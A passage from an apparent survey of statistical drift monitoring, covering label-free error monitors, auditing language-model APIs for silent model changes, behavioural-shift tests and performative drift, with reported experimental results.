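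The lower bound in production is the flagged share minus 3 percentage points and two margins for sampling error. The first margin is for the new cases and shrinks as they accumulate. The second is for the old loans and, with 1,000 of them, is about 4.3 points at the 95% level. The upper bound on the old share is 20% plus another 4.3 points, or about 24.3%. Even after many new cases, the flagged share therefore has to rise from 15% to about 32% before the alarm goes off.

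Because this test is so cautious, Amoukou and colleagues add a second one, which they use in their main experiments. The second test compares the lower bound with the old share of high-error cases that the monitor caught (12% in the example) instead of the full 20%. The flagged share then has to exceed 12% + 3% + 8.6%, or about 24%.

The 12% and the 3% add up to the 15% of old loans that the monitor flagged, so the second test only checks whether the monitor now flags more cases than before. The old labels affect which cases it flags, but otherwise it works like any other monitor that tracks a single summary of the inputs.

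Both tests can be slow to detect drift after a long stable period, because the flagged share is calculated over every case since deployment. If the flagged share of new cases doubled from 15% to 30% after 10,000 normal cases, the running share would need more than 13,000 further cases to pass the second test's threshold.

### What the error estimates detected

In the first large experiment, Amoukou and colleagues used data on house prices, bicycle rentals, home-equity credit and health. They removed most of one group of cases, such as those with a high value of some input, from the main model's training data, then gradually reintroduced it in production. This gave more than 7,000 artificial shifts. In the second experiment, they used US census data from 2014 to train a model for each state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and years from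 2014 to 2018.

The table compares their method with a simpler one that puts the average estimated error into the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas.

| Data | What the monitor tracks | Harmful shifts detected | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts | Share of flagged cases | 83% | 11% |
| Artificial shifts | Average estimated error | 67% | 41% |
| Census | Share of flagged cases | 48% | 1.9% |
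| Census | Average estimated error | 1% | 19% |

Tracking flagged cases worked much better, even though the estimators in the first experiment explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors. In the census data, detection came an average of about 430 cases after the shift.

The 83% is less impressive than it looks. In the artificial experiment, a shift counted as harmful if the same test raised an alarm when given the true errors. The figure measures how well estimates replace labels in this test, and leaves out any harm the test would miss even with labels. The group also appears to have been removed only from the main model's training data, so the estimator could learn in advance that the model did badly on the group that was about to return.

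The census experiment is more realistic because the estimator had been given data from only one state. The monitor missed just over half of the harmful shifts. However, any rise in the error rate counted as harmful, and some of these rises may have been tiny.

The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that the share of cases the monitor flags by mistake is no higher in production than in the old data. Amoukou and colleagues checked this assumption with the true labels and found that it held only about half the time. When it failed, the excess was often less than one percentage point. The margins for sampling error would usually cover an excess that small, but a user without labels can't check how large it is.

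### Disagreement between models

Many models may fit the old data about equally well. If they all give the same answer for a new case, the deployed model's prediction is probably reliable. If they disagree, the old data don't determine the answer, and the deployed model may be wrong.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, base a monitor called D3M on this idea:

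1. They train a neural network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over outputs instead of a single output. The average gives the deployed model's prediction, and random draws give alternative predictions.
2. They take a sample of old cases that the network did not train on, draw many sets of alternative predictions, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed model. They repeat this with many samples to find the normal range.
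3. They do the same with a sample of new cases of the same size. If the highest disagreement rate is in the top 10% of the normal range, they raise an alarm.

The second and third steps need no labels. The monitor also doesn't need the training data after deployment, which matters for hospitals that may not keep patient records on every device. An earlier method, Detectron, needs that data because it trains new models to disagree with the deployed one each time it checks.

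Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on heart patients from different hospitals, on CIFAR-10.1 (a newer set of photographs that closely resembles CIFAR-10), and on tissue slides from different hospitals. The models did worse on the new data in all three, so a good monitor should raise an alarm. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each method raised an alarm, with samples of 10 and 50 cases.

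| Method | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | Photographs, 10 | Photographs, 50 | Tissue, 10 | Tissue, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38 | 69 | 40 | 74 | 89 | 99 |
| Detectron | 24 | 82 | 37 | 83 | 97 | 96 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 15 | 98 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 59 |
| Black-box shift detection | 13 | 46 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 87 |

The disagreement methods did far better on the photographs, where the change is subtle. D3M was about as good as Detectron overall but less consistent. With 50 heart patients, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

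All three shifts were harmful, so these results don't show whether D3M ignores harmless ones. A test on hospital records gives better evidence. The model learned from patients admitted before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, and its performance barely changed in later years. D3M raised few alarms, and fewer than the other methods. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged up to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell, and D3M and every other method detected the change.

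Amoukou and colleagues compared Detectron with their own monitor on the health data. With 8,593 production cases, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their monitor detected 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false. Detectron also raised an alarm in 66% of 100-case samples taken before any shift began. That rate is surprisingly high for a method that compares new disagreement with normal disagreement, so their setup of Detectron may be partly responsible.

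D3M's theory assumes that the rule linking inputs to labels hasn't changed. If the deployed model then makes more errors on the new data, at least one alternative, the true rule, fits the old data and disagrees with the model more often on the new data.

A rise in disagreement doesn't imply harm. Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that a large enough rise does, but its condition can't be met if the inputs have changed. The rise has to be at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small allowance for error on the old data and κ is at least the largest change in the probability of any event. Disagreement between two models is an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ.

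An alarm from D3M therefore means only that the model could be doing worse. Amoukou and colleagues give the example of a perfect classifier whose inputs move into a region with no training data. The classifier is still right every time, but other models that fit the training data disagree with it there, so a disagreement monitor may raise an alarm.

D3M can also miss harm when the deployed model is poor. The alternatives may then disagree with it as much on old data as on new. If so, the detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate regardless of sample size.

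### Betting on unusual errors

Conformal test martingales apply the betting method to how unusual each new case is. (A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value, like the money in a fair bet.) In Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, the main version needs the correct answer for each new case:

1. Measure the model's error on the new case.
2. Compute a p-value, the share of cases with an error at least as large. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
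3. Bet on the next p-value. A bet on low values multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, so an error in the top tenth raises it by at least 40%.
4. Raise an alarm when the money reaches 100 times its starting value, which limits the probability of ever having a false alarm to 1%.

An ordinary martingale of this kind responds to any change in the distribution of errors, even an improvement. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, such martingales behaved similarly during slow harmless and slow harmful drifts. They also failed to detect a harmful shift from before monitoring began, because they compared the new cases only with each other.

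Prinster and colleagues reduce the first problem by weighting the old cases to resemble the new ones. If younger patients become more common, the model's past errors on younger patients count for more. A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, determines when the weighting starts and helps explain an alarm. If both martingales have risen, the inputs have probably changed too much for weighting to correct. If only the main one has risen, concept drift is more likely.

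On survey data about medical spending, the weighted version avoided the alarms that the ordinary version raised after a harmless change in the inputs. The researchers then simulated concept drift in three datasets and compared their method with Podkopaev and Ramdas's. Both methods had a false-alarm limit of 1%. The table gives the average number of labeled cases before an alarm.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
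|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The martingale was three to five times faster, partly because it only has to show that the errors follow a different distribution. The other method has to show that the measured risk has risen, which is harder. The martingale's false-alarm limit also assumes that the weights are exactly right, but in practice another model estimates them.

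Without labels, only the martingale on the inputs remains, and it can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

### When the errors move to other cases

An error estimator is trained on old cases, so it can identify only where the model used to fail. Suppose the lender's monitor in the earlier example flags self-employed applicants. One possible change is that interest rates rise and salaried borrowers with variable-rate loans begin to default, while the mix of applicants stays the same. Another is that more self-employed people apply, but their incomes have become steadier and the model now predicts their repayments well.

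| Situation | Applicants flagged | High errors among flagged | High errors among others | High errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 15% | 80% | 9.4% | 20% |
| Salaried borrowers default | 15% | 80% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Self-employed become predictable | 40% | 20% | 9.4% | 13.6% |

In the first case, high errors nearly double, but the flagged share doesn't change. D3M is also no more likely than usual to raise an alarm, because the applications look the same.

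In the second case, the alarm goes off even though the model has improved. The share of applicants flagged by mistake has risen from 3% to 32%, which breaks the assumption behind the false-alarm limit. The lender would see only that the flagged share had risen to 40%, which is also what it would see if the new applicants were as unpredictable as the old ones.

The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas would respond correctly in both cases, once enough labels had arrived. Retraining the estimator would also help but would need the same labels.

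## Language models served through an API

Many companies use a language model that an outside provider runs. Their software sends a prompt through an application programming interface (API), and the provider returns text. The provider may later fine-tune the model (train it further), quantize it (store its weights with fewer bits to save memory) or replace it with a cheaper one, often without telling customers.

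A language model served through an API is in one respect easier to monitor than a credit scorecard, because a customer can send it the same prompts every week, while a lender can't choose its applicants. Since the inputs stay the same, any lasting change in the answers comes from the model or from the hardware and software that serve it. Developers also don't have to wait for labels, because they can write the correct answers once and reuse them for every later version. However, they can't use fixed prompts to detect changes in what real users ask.

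Comparing the answers still takes statistics, because language models usually generate text partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the output is. At temperature 0 the model picks the most probable token (a word or part of a word), and at temperature 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare an API with a trusted copy of the model. The copy can be the weights that the developer published, or the same API at an earlier date. Their test works as follows:

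1. Choose the prompts. In the main experiments, these were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. Collect about ten completions per prompt from the trusted copy and the same number from the API, each up to 50 tokens long.
3. Compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets, using a kernel that counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token.
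4. Obtain a p-value by permutation, or by repeatedly drawing both samples from the trusted copy to see how large the MMD gets by chance.

The choice of kernel matters because long completions are rarely identical, and with ten completions per prompt there may be no exact copies. A kernel that counts only exact matches would give "the cat sat down" and "the dog sat down" a similarity of zero, even though they match in three of four positions.

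In simulations with five models, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text. It was much weaker when the only difference was that the API stored weights in 16 bits instead of 32. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with a power above 50% after 42 training steps. It did so even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so training on one subject changes a model's text on others.

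In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, counting each model served by each provider as one endpoint. An endpoint failed only if its text differed from that of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the published weights. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all four run by Perplexity. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, one of Gao's co-authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

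An endpoint can fail the test without giving worse answers. On a set of programming problems, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints. Some pairs had a large MMD but similar accuracy because both models failed nearly every problem, though in different ways.

### Missed substitutions and false alarms

Two papers from 2025 found the test less powerful. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to detect 8-bit versions of several Llama models. For the smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate of false alarms. Power was higher for the larger models, but it also fell to about 5% when the quantized model wrote only a fifth of the answers. A provider could therefore avoid detection by sending only some requests to the quantized model. These results conflict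 with the high power that Gao and colleagues report against 8-bit models, although both teams used 25 Wikipedia prompts and 50-token completions. Cai and colleagues obtained their p-values by permutation, which can reduce power, but probably not by this much.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, also could not reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral with 100 completions per test, even with their own method. That method takes one answer from the API for each of 100 everyday prompts and ranks it among 100 answers from a local copy of the model by how predictable its words are. If the models are identical, the ranks should spread evenly. The test usually had more power than MMD against 4-bit models, and a dishonest provider would find it harder to recognize the prompts and answer them with the genuine model.

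Differences in serving software can also cause alarms. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral on a Hugging Face service, the MMD test raised an alarm in every trial. The service left out the space at the start of each answer. This moved every character one position to the left, so a kernel that compares texts position by position found few matches. After the researchers restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21%. It was 14% even when they compared the same model on two of their own graphics processors.

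Even at temperature 0, the same model may give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round the results of addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and that order can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one large model at temperature 0 produced 80 different outputs. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services at temperature 0, and the outputs never exactly matched those of a local copy.

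Karvonen and colleagues set their alarm threshold to allow for this variation. They run the genuine model on every combination of hardware and software that they consider acceptable, and raise an alarm only for results outside the range of those runs. Their method recomputes each token with the same random seed as the provider, so it needs the model's weights. It can detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. But accepting more variation makes small changes harder to detect. When they accepted two types of graphics processor, a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 became hard to distinguish from normal variation in one of their two main models.

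A monitor that doesn't allow for an endpoint's normal variation can raise alarms almost constantly. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline. After each alarm, the latest answers become the new baseline. In tests on the researchers' own server, the monitor raised exactly one alarm for each deliberate change. In November 2025 they used it on several providers of the Kimi K2 model. Nearly every check of DeepInfra raised an alarm, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, raised none. The DeepInfra alarms could reflect real differences if the provider was spreading requests over different machines, but they were too frequent to help anyone decide when to investigate. An alarm at another provider,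 Parasail, was more useful, and the company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

### Detecting a change from a single token

Frequent checks with Model Equality Testing are expensive because they need long completions. Sampled text also carries little information about small changes. Suppose an update raises the probability of a token from 50% to 51%. Detecting this only by counting how often the token appears requires about 39,000 answers from each version for 80% power at the 5% significance level.

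Some APIs report the probabilities themselves, usually as logarithms for the five to 20 most probable tokens. In this example the logarithm would rise from −0.693 to −0.673, and the customer could read it directly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers in a method called Logprob Tracking, which they presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. They send the one-letter prompt "x", request a single token, and repeat this several times. For each token i in the reported lists, they average its log probability before and after the possible change. The statistic is the average absolute difference over all n tokens:

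S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|

Here a_i and b_i are the two averages for token i. The reported values vary slightly between identical requests, so a permutation test checks whether S is larger than this noise would explain. The prompt does not have to be related to the change, because ordinary fine-tuning alters nearly all of a model's weights.

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a method that needs only the returned tokens. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the two most probable first tokens of the answer are almost equally likely.

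The reason for looking for ties is that a low temperature magnifies small differences. A model gives each token a score, called a logit. If two tokens lead all others and their logits differ by g, the probability of the higher one at temperature T is

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

At temperature 1, a logit gap of 0.01 between the top two tokens gives the leading token a probability of 50.25%, which is hard to distinguish from a tie. At temperature 0.001, the same gap gives it 99.995%. At this low temperature, a tiny update that breaks a tie takes the model from producing both tokens to almost always producing one. The same update has no visible effect on a prompt where one token clearly leads. Rounding and noise in serving systems make near-ties common.

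The method has two stages:

1. Send a large number of very short prompts three times each at temperature 0. Keep five that gave more than one answer, and sample each of them 50 times as a reference.
2. At each later check, send the five prompts three times each, and measure how far the shares of each answer have moved from the reference.

Using several prompts reduces false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples will all be the same token 25% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is about 0.1%.

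Both papers tested their methods on TinyChange, a benchmark that Chauvin and colleagues built by slightly altering small open models through fine-tuning, added noise or deleted weights. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that a changed model produces a larger statistic than an unchanged one. The costs are for hourly sampling at OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1.

| Method | What it reads | AUROC | Cost per year |
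|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob Tracking | Log probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | Multiple-choice answers | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token completions of 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Border inputs | One token, three times for each of five prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 | Completions | 0.88 | $67 |

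The last two rows come from the 2026 paper, which used nine models instead of five and included smaller changes, so the AUROCs are only roughly comparable across papers. The costs of the first three methods are for one answer per prompt per hour, so collecting the ten answers per prompt used in each test takes ten hours.

Logprob Tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. It reached an AUROC of 0.9 when only about 0.1% of a model's weights were deleted, while Model Equality Testing needed half of them deleted to reach the same score. The border-input method had an AUROC of 0.87 for detecting a single fine-tuning step.

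Hourly checks with an AUROC of 0.9 would still produce many false alarms, so Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule on real services. They raised an alarm only when the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeded 1.0, which corresponds to token probabilities typically changing by a factor of about 2.7. This rule would probably miss a single fine-tuning step. In more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints, it flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers asked four providers about some earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

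The border-input method flagged eight changes across 53 endpoints over 23 days. One occurred because Together AI began answering requests for a Mistral model with a newer, larger one in January 2026, according to the company's public changelog. Neither method can distinguish a new model from a change in the serving system. Chauvin argues in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that small changes are fine if providers disclose them, so that customers can check their own applications.

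A customer who only wants to check whether a reseller is substituting a different model can use a much less sensitive test. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They ask a model to choose from short lists of numbers, letters or colors, because models differ in which "random" choices they favor. Once the customer has stored reference answers from the genuine model, the test takes 250 requests to the reseller and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. It detected substitutions at high rates across 240 pairs drawn from 16 recent models, but it may also reject the genuine model when a reseller overrides the customer's settings.

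### Testing a chosen behaviour

A customer may not mind if the wording of a model's answers changes, as long as the model doesn't become abusive or worse at translation. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test for changes in one behaviour and allow small ones. A scoring function rates each answer between 0 and 1 on that behaviour, such as toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the distance D between the old and new distributions of scores is at most a tolerance ε.

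The test is sequential and uses bets, like the tests of decline rates and model errors described earlier. Both versions of the model answer the same prompt, and their answers receive the scores b and b′. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier scores, looks for a pattern that separates the two versions. The imaginary money is then multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

D is the largest average difference φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network of the permitted type could achieve. If D is at most ε, the multiplier averages at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1. The bettor can't expect to make money from a change within the tolerance, so the usual limit on false alarms still holds.

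Richter and colleagues set ε to zero and compared three safety-trained models with versions they had fine-tuned to remove the safety training. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs, using at most 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the test raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs.

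The tolerance was set by measuring a change considered acceptable. In the toxicity experiment, this was the distance of 0.0038 that different sampling settings produced in the original Llama 3. Fine-tuning the model on five groups of unrelated tasks, such as mathematics and translation, made all five resulting versions more toxic. At this tolerance, the test detected all five in every run. At higher tolerances it detected fewer, as it should.

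For translation, they set ε at 0.0072, the effect of adding a few worked examples to the prompt. They then replaced Llama 3 with Aya 23, a multilingual model, and nearly every run raised an alarm after 100 prompts. Aya 23 was much better at translation, averaging 0.297 against Llama 3's 0.168. Like the population stability index, the test responds to improvements as well as declines.

The method depends on a scoring function. Toxicity scores come from another model, which can make mistakes, and the translation score compares each answer with a correct translation. There may be no reliable score for behaviours such as deception. The test can also miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger, because ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger.

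Choosing a score in advance also means that the monitor may miss changes nobody thought of. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor choose what to measure as data arrive. Their method works on a stream of real inputs or outputs rather than on fixed prompts. For each new item X_t, the monitor does the following:

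1. It uses the earlier items to guess what has changed, and turns the guess into a function f_t that should be higher after the change.
2. It computes the return r_t, which is f_t(X_t) minus the average of f_t over a calibration set of items from before monitoring began.
3. It updates its total money M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λr_t), where λ is the size of the bet. The added 1 starts a new bet with every item, so a long quiet period doesn't use up the money.
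4. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With a threshold of 1,000, a false alarm takes at least 1,000 items on average.

That guarantee is exact only in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set, but 30 items were enough in the experiments. The monitor must choose f_t without using the calibration set, because otherwise it would compare new items with data it had already used to make the guess.

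One version of the monitor looks for changes in numerical summaries of the text. Another uses yes-or-no questions that a language model generates. In a stream of restaurant reviews, Zhou and colleagues raised the share that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%. The question-based version learned to use questions about ambiance and detected the change faster than the other practical monitors. It was even faster than a fixed monitor that the researchers had designed to track ambiance from the start, because the example texts they wrote for that monitor did not match the real reviews well.

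They also tested the monitor on clinical notes drafted by an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco, and on doctors' edits to those drafts, from before and after a known model update. The numerical version detected the update faster, but hospital staff found the questions more useful. The questions showed that doctors restructured the drafts and deleted unnecessary text less often after the update. Many of the doctors also said the notes had improved, so this was another alarm caused mainly by an improvement.

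### Why a no-change hypothesis is useless during training

Unlike someone monitoring an API, who hopes the model hasn't changed, a trainer changes the model on purpose. A detector that can recognize a single fine-tuning step will raise an alarm after practically every round of training, since a round usually contains many steps. The null hypothesis that the model hasn't changed is false before the test begins, so a small p-value shows only that the trainer collected enough answers to detect the change.

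Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters and uses less compute, only delays the problem. In one small model, Chauvin and colleagues found that one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step, but after 256 LoRA steps they had moved about as far as after one ordinary step.

A no-change test still has one minor use in training, as a check on the software. If a sensitive detector finds no difference after a training round, the new weights may never have reached the server. The test can't help a trainer decide whether to continue, stop or return to an earlier version.

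Adding a tolerance makes the test useful for that decision. Suppose a model refused 95% of a fixed set of harmful requests before training, and the trainer will accept a fall of up to two percentage points. The table compares a test for any fall with a test for a fall of more than two points. Both tests use the 5% significance level and treat the answers as independent.

| Answers from each version | Refusals after the round | Test for any fall | Test for a fall of more than two points |
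|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 94% | Alarm | No alarm |
| 2,000 | 90% | Alarm | Alarm |
| 100 | 90% | No alarm | No alarm |

The test for any fall gives the same result for the first two rounds, although only the fall in the second is larger than the trainer will accept. The last row shows that a test with a tolerance still needs enough answers.

The trainer also has to choose a behaviour that training should not change. If the training is meant to improve mathematics, the distribution of answers to mathematics questions should change, and an alarm about that is no reason to stop. Refusals of harmful requests should stay about the same, so a large change in them is worth investigating. Richter and colleagues propose using their test this way when a company continues to fine-tune a model and wants to detect drastic changes in areas unrelated to the training. The test still needs a tolerance,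 because training on one subject slightly changes behaviour on others.

The choice of reference matters as much as the tolerance. If the trainer compares each round only with the previous one, ten rounds that each lose two points can lower refusals from 95% to 75% without raising an alarm. Leshin and colleagues reset the baseline after every alarm, which works for detecting separate changes but would hide this kind of gradual loss. The original model is the better reference for behaviour that should stay the same, but it soon becomes outdated for behaviour that should improve. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the similar point that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for deployed agents that learn.

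Border inputs are especially unsuitable for tracking a model through training. Once an update has broken a tie, the model gives the same answer to that prompt every time, so the answers reveal little about how much more the model changes. The trainer would have to search for new border inputs after each round. A fixed set of scored prompts remains usable, and its scores can be compared directly across rounds.

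Monitoring-by-Betting also tests for any change, so its alarm would be as predictable as the others. The questions it learns could still be useful because they describe what has changed. A trainer could read them after each round, find an unexpected change such as shorter answers or fewer warnings, and add a score for it to the fixed set.

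## A data stream changed by the model's own predictions

In the earlier cases, the data changed because the world did or because somebody altered the model, but a model's predictions can also change the data. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts.

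Performative drift is a change in the data caused by the deployed model's own predictions. It can be self-fulfilling, as when a lender charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it predicts will default, which makes them more likely to default. It can also be self-negating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon return to the hospital, so that staff give them extra care and fewer return. The hospital example is concept drift, but performative drift can also be covariate shift, as when a triage system changes which patients come in.

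### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying the model with those parameters. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption and define the performative risk, a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

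PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is a case with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss. A bank can't minimize this directly because it doesn't know how borrowers would respond to a model it has never used. It can only retrain repeatedly, each time collecting data under the current model, fitting the best model to those data, and deploying it.

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might do better on the data that different model would produce.

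Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data change little enough when the model changes. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data move when the model's parameters θ change, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data.

Without such conditions, retraining may never converge. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more. The road is then clear after a high prediction and jammed after a low one, so the retrained prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A drift monitor would raise an alarm after every retraining, even though the app's own predictions caused every change.

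"Optimal" refers only to the loss. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of 0.5 + θX, and the true probability is 0.5 + μX + εθX. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable model predicts 64.3% when X is 1, which matches the true probability. The optimal model predicts 75% when the true probability is 67.5%. The optimal model still has a lower squared error, 0.225 against 0.230, because its predictions move the true probability further from 50% and so make outcomes easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this steering, as opposed to learning. A lender could steer by pushing risky borrowers into default, which would improve its predictions but harm its customers.

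### A loop that settles at the worst point

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that retraining can converge to the worst available model. Its formula can describe a video site that chooses how strongly to promote a type of video, on a scale θ from 0 to 1. Promotion brings in θz, where z is the viewers' interest, and costs θ²/2.

The site treats viewers' interest as independent of promotion. For a fixed z, profit is highest at θ = z, so each retraining sets θ to the interest measured in the previous round. In reality, promotion creates the interest, with z = 0.75θ. The true profit is therefore 0.75θ² − 0.5θ² = 0.25θ², which is highest at full promotion and lowest with no promotion.

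| Round | Promotion θ | Interest z | Change in z since last round | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.750 | – | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.563 | −0.188 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.422 | −0.141 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 0.237 | 0.178 | −0.059 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 0.178 | 0.133 | −0.044 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.042 | −0.014 | 0.001 |

A monitor could compare each round with the previous one and raise an alarm when interest changes by more than 0.05. It would stop raising alarms in round 6, when profit is down to 3% of its original level. If it compared each round with round 0 instead, the alarm would stay on permanently, but it would not show that retraining caused the change.

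More measurements of the same kind would not help, because by round 10 the site's promotion is almost exactly right for the interest it observes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, since the data there never show the model to be wrong. The site would have to promote the videos more to discover its mistake.

This is an extreme case because interest depends only on promotion. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies outcomes that also have a component the model can't affect, such as the quality of a video. With a suitable penalty on large predictions, retraining then converges to a multiple of that component, even when the feedback is much stronger.

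The size of the drift is also a poor guide to whether retraining is working. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2025) simulated borrowers who adjust their features in response to a credit model. Over ten rounds, accuracy fell from 72% to 63% for a model left unchanged and stayed at 72% for one retrained every round with full labels. Yet the data moved about 18% further from their starting point under retraining, because each new model led borrowers to change their features in a new direction.

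### Better discrimination, worse survival

Even labels can give false reassurance. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumor growth and treats only patients with a good prognosis. These patients have slow-growing tumors, which respond less well to radiotherapy than fast-growing ones.

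Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumors and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone was treated, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumors and 50% of those with fast-growing ones survived six months. Without treatment, survival among patients with fast-growing tumors falls to 30%. Overall survival drops from 60% to 50%, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups now differ more in survival. A monitor on the inputs detects no change because the mix of tumors is the same.

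Conversely, a model that directs effective treatment to high-risk patients can lose AUROC because the treatment works. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model that is well calibrated before and after deployment is useless for deciding treatment, because it has not changed any outcomes.

### CheckerBoard detection

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, test for performative drift by replacing the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. Their method, CheckerBoard detection, works as follows for two classes:

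1. Choose one input feature and divide its range into strips. In the main experiments the feature runs from −1 to 1, with one strip on each side of zero.
2. Predict class 1 for every case in one strip and class 0 for every case in the other, whatever the model would have predicted.
3. After a fixed number of cases, called a trial, swap the two predictions. Plotted against time, the pattern looks like a checkerboard.
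4. For each trial and class, take the cases assigned to that class among the first 100 and the last 100. Measure how much the density of correctly predicted cases, meaning their share, changed between the two windows. These changes form group A. The changes for incorrectly predicted cases form group B.
5. At the end of the stream, compare the groups with a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the values together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Raise an alarm if the p-value for either class is below 0.01.

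Suppose that approving good borrowers attracts more people like them. In a strip where everyone is approved, the share of good borrowers might rise from 50% to 60% during a trial. After the swap, the share stops rising there and starts rising in the other strip. Drift from outside is unlikely to follow the swaps, so its effects should roughly cancel over many trials. A regular cycle could still distort the result if it matched the trial length, as a daily cycle would if each trial lasted exactly one day. Random swaps would reduce this risk.

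### What the simulations found

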